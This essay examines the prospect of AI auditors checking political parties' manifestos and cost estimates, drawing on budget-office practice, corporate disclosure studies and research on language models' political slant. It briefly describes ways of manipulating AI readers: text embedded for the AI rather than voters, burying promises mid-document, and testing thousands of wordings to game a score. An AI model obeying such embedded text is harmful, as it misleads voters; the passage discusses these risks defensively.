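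A full costing also has to estimate how many people a measure would affect, how they would respond, and what would happen without it. Researchers could test models on this against official scores, since the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published 779 cost estimates in 2025 (CBO 2026). They would have to use bills that CBO scored after a model's training ended, because the model might otherwise repeat a published figure. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Even a perfect match would only show that the model can reproduce CBO's judgements, including any bias in them.

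### Judging truth

Sagimbayeva and colleagues note that two false statements may be consistent with each other. An auditor that checks only consistency would therefore pass a programme whose plans all rest on the same false claim.

To catch such a claim, an auditor needs evidence from outside the programme, and finding a current, reliable document is a large part of a fact-checker's work. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, Claude and Qwen usually reported when the relevant passage was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. These rates are high, but a reader can't tell which answers are wrong, and parties change their positions after a model's training ends.

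The Italian experiment showed that many political claims have no correct answer to check them against. There is some evidence on forecasts, such as a claim that a tax cut will pay for itself, but no settled answer. An AI auditor can report what independent economists expect, and should present it as an estimate rather than a verdict of true or false.

### What is in use

The systems that voters can already use mostly explain what parties want. Systems that check promises are still at an earlier stage.

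| Status | System | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| In public use | General chatbots | Answer questions about parties and voting |
| In public use | wahl.chat and ElectoMate | Explain party platforms in conversation |
| In public use | PolicyEngine | Calculates taxes and benefits, with AI explanations |
| Adopted by a government office | AI tools at California's finance department | Help staff analyse what bills would cost |
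| Research prototype | Antonakaki and Ioannidis's system | Compares ministers' promises with laws |
| Proposed | Routine monitoring of parties' statements | Would flag inconsistencies across platforms and over time |

Voting advisers such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer match voters to parties through fixed questionnaires, using positions that the parties helped to set out. Newer AI tools let voters ask their own questions, but nobody approves each answer in advance. Peters and colleagues cite earlier tests of such tools that found deviations of 25–54% from parties' official positions. They also cite a study which found that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI for political information during the 2024 British general election, so errors can reach many people. European law requires providers to assess the risks of AI that influences elections, but Peters and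 colleagues say that no standard audit exists.

California shows how a budget office might use AI without giving up control of the estimate. Its finance department made an agreement with the technology company Authorium to reduce the manual work of analysing bills, such as collecting figures from state agencies and searching data for background, StateScoop reported. Officials can check these figures and background details against the original sources more easily than they can check a finished estimate.

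Sagimbayeva and colleagues propose a system that would routinely collect what parties say on social media, in parliament and elsewhere, and compare it with their earlier statements. They warn that parties could use it to harass opponents, and say it would have to treat all parties equally.

None of these studies measured whether politicians behave differently when an AI system checks them. Benoit and colleagues, Peters and colleagues and the others tested how accurate the models were. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a tool that lets the public ask questions about Greek laws, but they didn't test whether it changed what ministers promised. The closest evidence is the Italian fact-checking lottery, in which software picked out the statements to check and human fact-checkers gave the verdicts.

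## How politicians and voters are likely to respond to AI auditors

No published study seems to have followed politicians before and after an AI system began to check them, so every forecast of their response is an inference. The nearest evidence comes from listed companies, whose reports investors have used software to read in bulk for two decades. Companies whose reports were often read this way changed their wording to suit the software, and newer AI tools appear to lead some companies to disclose less. Parties would have similar reasons to do both. They could also test a draft on an AI auditor thousands of times. Whoever wrote the auditor's instructions would have a lot of influence over its verdicts.

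### Companies that write for machines

American listed companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, which publishes them online. Software made 39% of the downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016. The heaviest users were hedge funds and banks, whose programs can look for good or bad news before anyone has time to read the text. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, examined 359,819 reports that 13,763 companies filed between 2003 and 2016. They counted downloads as automatic if one internet address fetched the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. They then used a company's automatic downloads over the past year to forecast how many machines would read its next report.

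The researchers also needed a change in the rules the machines used. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald, two finance researchers, published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents, and it became a standard tool for trading software. An older, general list from Harvard treats words such as "liability" as negative, although they are routine in company reports. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid words on the finance list after 2011, but not those on the general list.

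That is roughly what happened. The table shows the estimated difference between two companies when one has about six times as many automatic downloads as the other, a gap of one standard deviation.

| Feature of the reports or calls | Difference for the company with more machine readers |
|---|---|
| How easily software can extract text, numbers and tables | 0.18–0.24 standard deviations higher |
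| Words on the finance list, change after 2011 | About 1 fewer per 1,000 words (average: 16) |
| Words on the general list, change after 2011 | No fall |
| Positive tone of managers' voices in calls with investors | 0.28 standard deviations higher |

Until 2010, reports with many machine readers had followed the same trend as reports with few, and ordinary downloads had no clear relation to how easily software could process a report. The pattern recurred after 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that interprets whole sentences instead of counting words. By 2019, companies whose investors were better equipped to use AI had reduced the share of their sentences that BERT classes as negative, relative to other companies.

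The change in wording is small, and companies were not assigned machine readers at random. Some words, such as "misstatement" and "restatement", may have become rarer across all reports because companies made fewer serious accounting errors after the financial crisis. Cao and colleagues controlled for such events and got similar results. Fewer errors would also less easily explain why companies with many machine readers seem to have replaced words on the finance list with synonyms on the Harvard list, which improves a machine's score without giving investors new information. The finance list also became worse at predicting share returns after 2011, although published trading signals often weaken for other reasons.

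Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits changed their wording less, while those that needed to raise money changed it more. By analogy, parties might change their wording more than companies did, because hardly anybody can sue them over a manifesto and they need votes by a fixed date. But swapping in synonyms is far less likely to work against a modern language model than against a word list.

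### Writing for language models

The order of a document's sections can also affect how a language model reads it, because some models give less weight to the middle. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, runs a class in which students try to get a more favourable AI reading of a company report only by moving its sections around. Other students then try to undo the bias. Some companies already draft reports so that AI models will miss or play down unwelcome information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026).

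A party could put its least affordable promise in the middle of a 200-page manifesto for the same reason. An auditor could counter this by analysing each chapter separately and in varying order. Some authors may also include text addressed to the AI system instead of the voter. The auditor's designers therefore have to make it treat everything in a manifesto as material to check, never as an instruction, and test that it does so before an election.

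Format can matter even when nobody intends to mislead. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026), written for companies' investor relations staff, describes a study in which annual reports published as web pages had more influence on language models than PDFs. An AI auditor that searched the internet might give more weight to a party that published its documents as web pages.

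Writing for machines can also make a text more informative. The law firm Cooley's *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters* advises companies to replace "We expect growth to continue" with a forecast of 4–6% and the reasons for it. CPB staff ask parties for similar detail. An AI auditor could make parties more specific or merely more polished, depending on what it rewarded and what parties thought it rewarded.

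What an AI auditor rewards can differ from what politicians believe it rewards. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people who expect an AI system to assess them present themselves as more analytical, because they believe the system rewards that. The work covered twelve studies of job applications with 13,342 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*. Politicians who made the same assumption might replace moral arguments with technical ones, even if the auditor didn't reward the change.

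American campaigns have begun to adapt to chatbots, mainly to win voters rather than to pass an audit. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reported that campaigners are rewriting question-and-answer pages and policy positions so that chatbots can use them. The work is at an early stage, and Pat Dennis, the president of the liberal group American Bridge 21st Century, told NOTUS that "nobody has written that playbook yet."

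A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that models repeat a party's message more coherently when its campaign material, official records and press coverage all frame an issue the same way. A party can achieve that by being consistent, which is good, or by repeating a false claim everywhere. An auditor that checked a party's statements against other web pages could end up checking them against the party's own material. *The 'Do My Own Research' Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, written by campaign consultants for Campaigns & Elections, found that one candidate, Sherrill, controlled about half of the sources Google's AI cited about her.

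### Thousands of trial runs

A Dutch party gets two chances to revise its plan, and CPB staff see every version. Australia's budget office sets no such limit outside campaigns, but each request takes staff time, and the staff would probably notice if a party kept resubmitting the same policy in slightly different words. A party with access to an AI auditor could test a thousand versions overnight without anybody noticing.

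Cao and colleagues mention reports that companies' investor relations departments already run draft statements through algorithms before publishing them. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs (2025)* uses language models to simulate financial analysts' reactions, and presents this as an opportunity for managers to try different framings of the same message.

A party can raise its score by testing different wordings of a plan, even if the auditor has no exploitable flaw, as long as scores vary with the wording. Suppose an auditor scores plans out of 100 and a plan deserves 60, but rewording it shifts the score at random, with a standard deviation of five points. The party can test several versions and submit the one that scored highest.

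| Versions tested | Expected mark of the best version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 3 | 64 |
| 10 | 68 |
| 100 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 76 |

The policy is the same in every row. A rival with a slightly better plan and less patience would come out behind.

The auditor could reduce this advantage by rewording each submission, say 25 times, and averaging the marks. In the example, that would cut the standard deviation to one point and the gain from a thousand trials from 16 points to about three. Averaging would not correct systematic mistakes, such as always believing promises to cut red tape. A party that tests enough versions will probably find such mistakes, and the auditor's owner may not learn of them until all the parties have made the same promise.

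CPB economists can refuse a measure that exists only to improve the figures, because they have talked to the party and seen its earlier drafts. An AI auditor could keep a similar record if all requests went through one official service, which could also publish how many drafts each party had tested. But the record would be incomplete if parties could run the same model on their own computers. The CPB's choice about whether to publish its method is therefore harder with AI, because a published model would let parties test drafts privately as well as read the rules.

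One compromise would be to publish the general rules early and keep the exact model and instructions secret until all parties had submitted their plans. Publishing them afterwards would let outsiders check that every party got the same treatment. Parties would still face some of the uncertainty that Bos and Teulings wanted to avoid, but they would have more reason to improve their plans instead of polishing the wording.

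Unlimited testing with AI would also help parties that the CPB has no time for, by letting them correct mistakes privately. A small party without economists, for example, could find out in an afternoon that it had counted a saving twice.

### Vague promises and silent parties

Italian MPs made fewer false statements after a fact-check but no more true ones, and people can change their wording in a similar way when machines read it. The 2011 finance research also listed words that express uncertainty ("approximate"), weak commitment ("could") and strong commitment ("must"). Companies with many machine readers later used fewer words of all three kinds. Removing "could" from a promise makes it sound firmer without making it more likely to be kept, and removing "must" makes it harder to hold anyone to it.

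An AI auditor may also be more lenient toward vague promises than a human scorer. The CPB insists on specific measures, whereas models in the German election test often turned vague passages into clear positions. Designers could prevent this by having the auditor report "not specified" instead of guessing. If parties knew this phrase would appear beside their vague promises, they might supply the missing details, as Cooley advises companies to do.

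The best evidence on refusal comes from companies' earnings forecasts, which are voluntary. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* compares companies covered by technically trained financial analysts, who were more likely to use AI, with companies that had no such analysts. The two groups had similar disclosure habits before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Afterwards, the number of forecasts issued by the first group fell by 19.8% of the average. The fall was larger among companies with foreign operations, which are harder for AI to interpret.

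The proposed explanation is that AI errors protect companies that withhold forecasts. The researchers asked the version of ChatGPT available at the launch about companies' forecasts 10,000 times. It often made up forecasts, and did so more often for companies that had withheld theirs.

The same could happen to the unravelling that once pushed Dutch parties to take part in costing. In the earlier example, party D disclosed its €6 billion shortfall because voters would otherwise have assumed €7 billion. If voters relied on a chatbot that invented a €4 billion shortfall for a silent party four times out of ten, they would assume €5.8 billion on average, and D would do better to say nothing. Honest parties would also lose, since voters could no longer be sure that a good figure was real.

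This is one study of companies, and analysts' training is only a rough measure of who used AI. Technology may also have changed those companies' businesses in ways that made managers reluctant to forecast. The chatbot of 2022 was much less reliable than current models, so the effect may already be smaller.

The cost of disclosure also matters. *Disclosure under noisy information processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models companies that reach investors only through an error-prone intermediary. When disclosure costs little, every company discloses. When it costs more, the same conditions can lead to either of two outcomes, one with more disclosure than the other. An AI audit might take a party's specialists a day, whereas a Dutch costing takes months. If the model applies to parties, a fairly accurate auditor that requires little work could bring back nearly universal participation,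 and an inaccurate auditor could make not taking part more attractive.

### Political slant

Politicians who want to discredit a human scorer often point to the party affiliations of its staff. They would have more direct evidence against an AI auditor. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three political questionnaires, ten times each. On the Political Compass, which places people on an economic and a social scale, 96.3% of the placements were economically left-wing and socially libertarian. Rewording the request made little difference in a subset of seven models.

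A left-wing answer to a questionnaire doesn't show that a model would favour a left-wing budget. When the same researchers asked the models to judge the political leaning of 1,063 news articles, a model's position on the questionnaires did not significantly predict its errors. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 26 models the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. Their reference labels also described the news outlet rather than the individual article, and an outlet's articles do not all lean the same way.

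The slant also varies between versions of a model. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) asked 27 models to write essays on political propositions, first without a role and then from extreme standpoints. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged −0.6 on economic questions and its later GPT-5-mini averaged −6.2. Meta's Llama 2 would express positions covering 1.7% of the possible range, compared with 50.6% for Llama 4. The exact figures are uncertain because another AI model rated the essays. Still, an auditor that upgraded its model between two elections might judge the same manifesto differently.

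Instructions affect a model's political answers much more than the choice of model does. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on 70 questions in May 2026, collecting 63,700 answers. Each model answered with no ideological instruction and when told to adopt each of twelve ideologies, ranging from moderate to hardline. The instructions explained about 88% of the variation on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the models averaged about 56 by default and about 6 when told to be hardline authoritarians.

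This does not contradict the study of 26 models, in which the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation. Sakhawat and colleagues only reworded a neutral request, while Bućan and colleagues assigned opposing ideologies. The high percentages partly reflect that design, since a model asked to play both a communist and a free-marketeer will give different answers. The researchers also made the models pick one of five answers, which may have exaggerated the shifts. Still, the models hardly resisted, refusing only 1.19% of the time even when the researchers explicitly allowed them to.

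*Navigating the digital spectrum (2026)* reports that, on social questions, models told to be both left-wing and authoritarian followed the left-wing part of the instruction much more reliably than the authoritarian part. So telling an AI auditor to consider a programme from every political viewpoint might work better for some viewpoints than others.

In costing, an auditor's political slant would matter most in the assumptions. The sum of ten spending promises is the same whatever the auditor's politics, but its view of whether lower benefits lead people to find work can change a party's deficit by billions. None of these studies tested that. A simple test would be to submit the same programme under the name of a left-wing party and then a right-wing one, and compare the verdicts. According to Bućan and colleagues, Anthropic already uses a similar technique, comparing models' answers to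 paired political requests.

### Owners, governments and the instructions

AI companies can change the politics of their models, and several have published their aims. Anthropic seeks "political even-handedness", and OpenAI emphasises objectivity. Google at first restricted what its Gemini model could say about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that these are political choices and that all have drawbacks. They cite research in which training models to be more truthful made them lean left. Moving a model back to the centre might therefore make it less accurate. An auditor would have to put accuracy first and accept the accusations of bias.

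AI companies do not always announce changes to their models. Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, its measurements suggested that GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler say this can't prove the company reacted to the debate. But even an accidental change like this would be unacceptable in an election audit, because a party assessed that week would be treated differently from one assessed the week after.

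There is little direct evidence of governments pressing companies to change their models' verdicts, though Metaxa and Engler believe that companies respond to "prevailing political headwinds" as well as to their leaders' goals. Governments regulate AI companies and buy from them, so ministers can apply pressure without passing a law. Hungary's government had to cut its fiscal council's funding in public to silence it, whereas somebody might be able to make an AI auditor milder just by editing a paragraph of its instructions.

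An edit to an AI auditor's instructions could look harmless and still decide whether a party's plan balances. The CPB publishes caps on the savings that a party can count without naming the services affected. An AI auditor's instructions might instead say "count only savings that the party has specified" or "assume that reasonable savings are achievable", both of which sound neutral.

The safeguards that protect human scorers took decades to develop, and an AI auditor run by a private company would start with few of them.

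| Safeguard | Human scorers | AI auditor run by a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Laws establish CBO and protect the OBR's leaders | None, unless a legislature creates it |
| Who answers for the result | A named director, whom MPs can question | The company, which may say that the model produced it |
| Method | Published rules, such as the CPB's start note | Instructions that the company may keep secret |
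| Baseline | The same for every party | Whatever the operator or user supplies |
| Changes | Usually announced, sometimes during a costing | Possible at any time, sometimes unannounced |
| Main weakness | Funding and appointments | The owner's interests |

A public body could fix several of these problems by running its own copy of a model whose weights anyone can download. It could keep the same version throughout a campaign, publish the instructions afterwards and put its director's name on the results. It would be a human scorer with better tools, much like California's finance department. It would also need people who could tell when the model was wrong, and paying them would use up some of the savings from using the model.

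Competition between private auditors is another possible safeguard. If one company's auditor favoured a party, others could expose it. But each party would probably quote whichever verdict suited it, and voters would lose the single shared number that makes Dutch costings hard to ignore. Several auditors might also make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Bućan and colleagues, which tested seven models from seven companies, hardline authoritarian instructions shifted the models' answers to individual questions in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. On about three-quarters of the questions, all seven moved in the same direction.

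### How voters would use the verdicts

Dutch costing mainly influences parties through other politicians, but AI could reach voters directly. In a March 2026 poll that Metaxa and Engler cite, 39% of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics, even if only rarely. Many voters will ask a chatbot whether a party's promises add up, even if no official AI auditor exists.

Voters may be too easily convinced by an AI auditor's verdict. Metaxa and Engler describe a test of 19 models on more than 700 political issues, in which answers packed with factual claims were the most persuasive. Techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An audit consists almost entirely of factual claims, so a wrong audit could be very convincing. Voters who dislike a verdict might instead distrust it, as many Republicans distrust fact-checkers, but this is a guess, because fact-checkers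 are a different kind of scorer.

Chatbots also increasingly store information about their users. Two neighbours who ask about the same manifesto may get different verdicts because the chatbot has a record that one is a nurse and the other owns a shop. This could help explain how a tax plan would affect each household, but it is a poor way to hold a party to account, because the party can reasonably reply that it doesn't know what verdict either neighbour got.

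### What an AI auditor could do better

Despite these risks, AI auditors would have advantages over human scorers, most clearly in capacity. The CPB lacks the staff to cost every manifesto and leaves out most small measures. An AI system could at least list every party's measures and check each for missing details, leaving the harder estimates to economists.

An AI auditor could also work continuously. In Australia and Canada, where parties often publish their costings late, it could analyse each promise on the day a party announced it and record which ones still had no funding. Human fact-checkers may catch the same politician only every few months, whereas an AI system could check every verifiable statement. Politicians would then expect to get caught, which might deter them more than an occasional verdict does. But a politician who receives ten negative verdicts a week may care less about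 each one, especially if rivals receive just as many.

Software already makes it harder to hide things in long documents. Bloomberg Government reports that investors use AI to find changes in a company's accounting policies by comparing its reports over several years. Journalists could compare manifestos in the same way and ask why a promise from the last election is missing. Parties could also publish the full list of measures they submit for costing, since its length would no longer put readers off.

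Equal treatment would be easier to demonstrate with an AI auditor, though still not guaranteed. When a Dutch party complains that the CPB treated a rival more generously, an outsider can't repeat the conversations between a party and its contact person at the bureau. If the auditor were a fixed model with published instructions, the outsider could run it again on both parties' plans. Identical rules can still favour some kinds of plan, as the CPB's do.

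Finally, an AI auditor doesn't need a party's permission. Parties might respond by publishing fewer figures, as in Britain, but an auditor could still find contradictions in what they did publish. Spotting the contradiction in the PVV's 2025 promises on nuclear power takes careful reading but no economic model, so an AI system could have reported it the day the manifesto appeared. It's unclear whether the party's voters would have minded.
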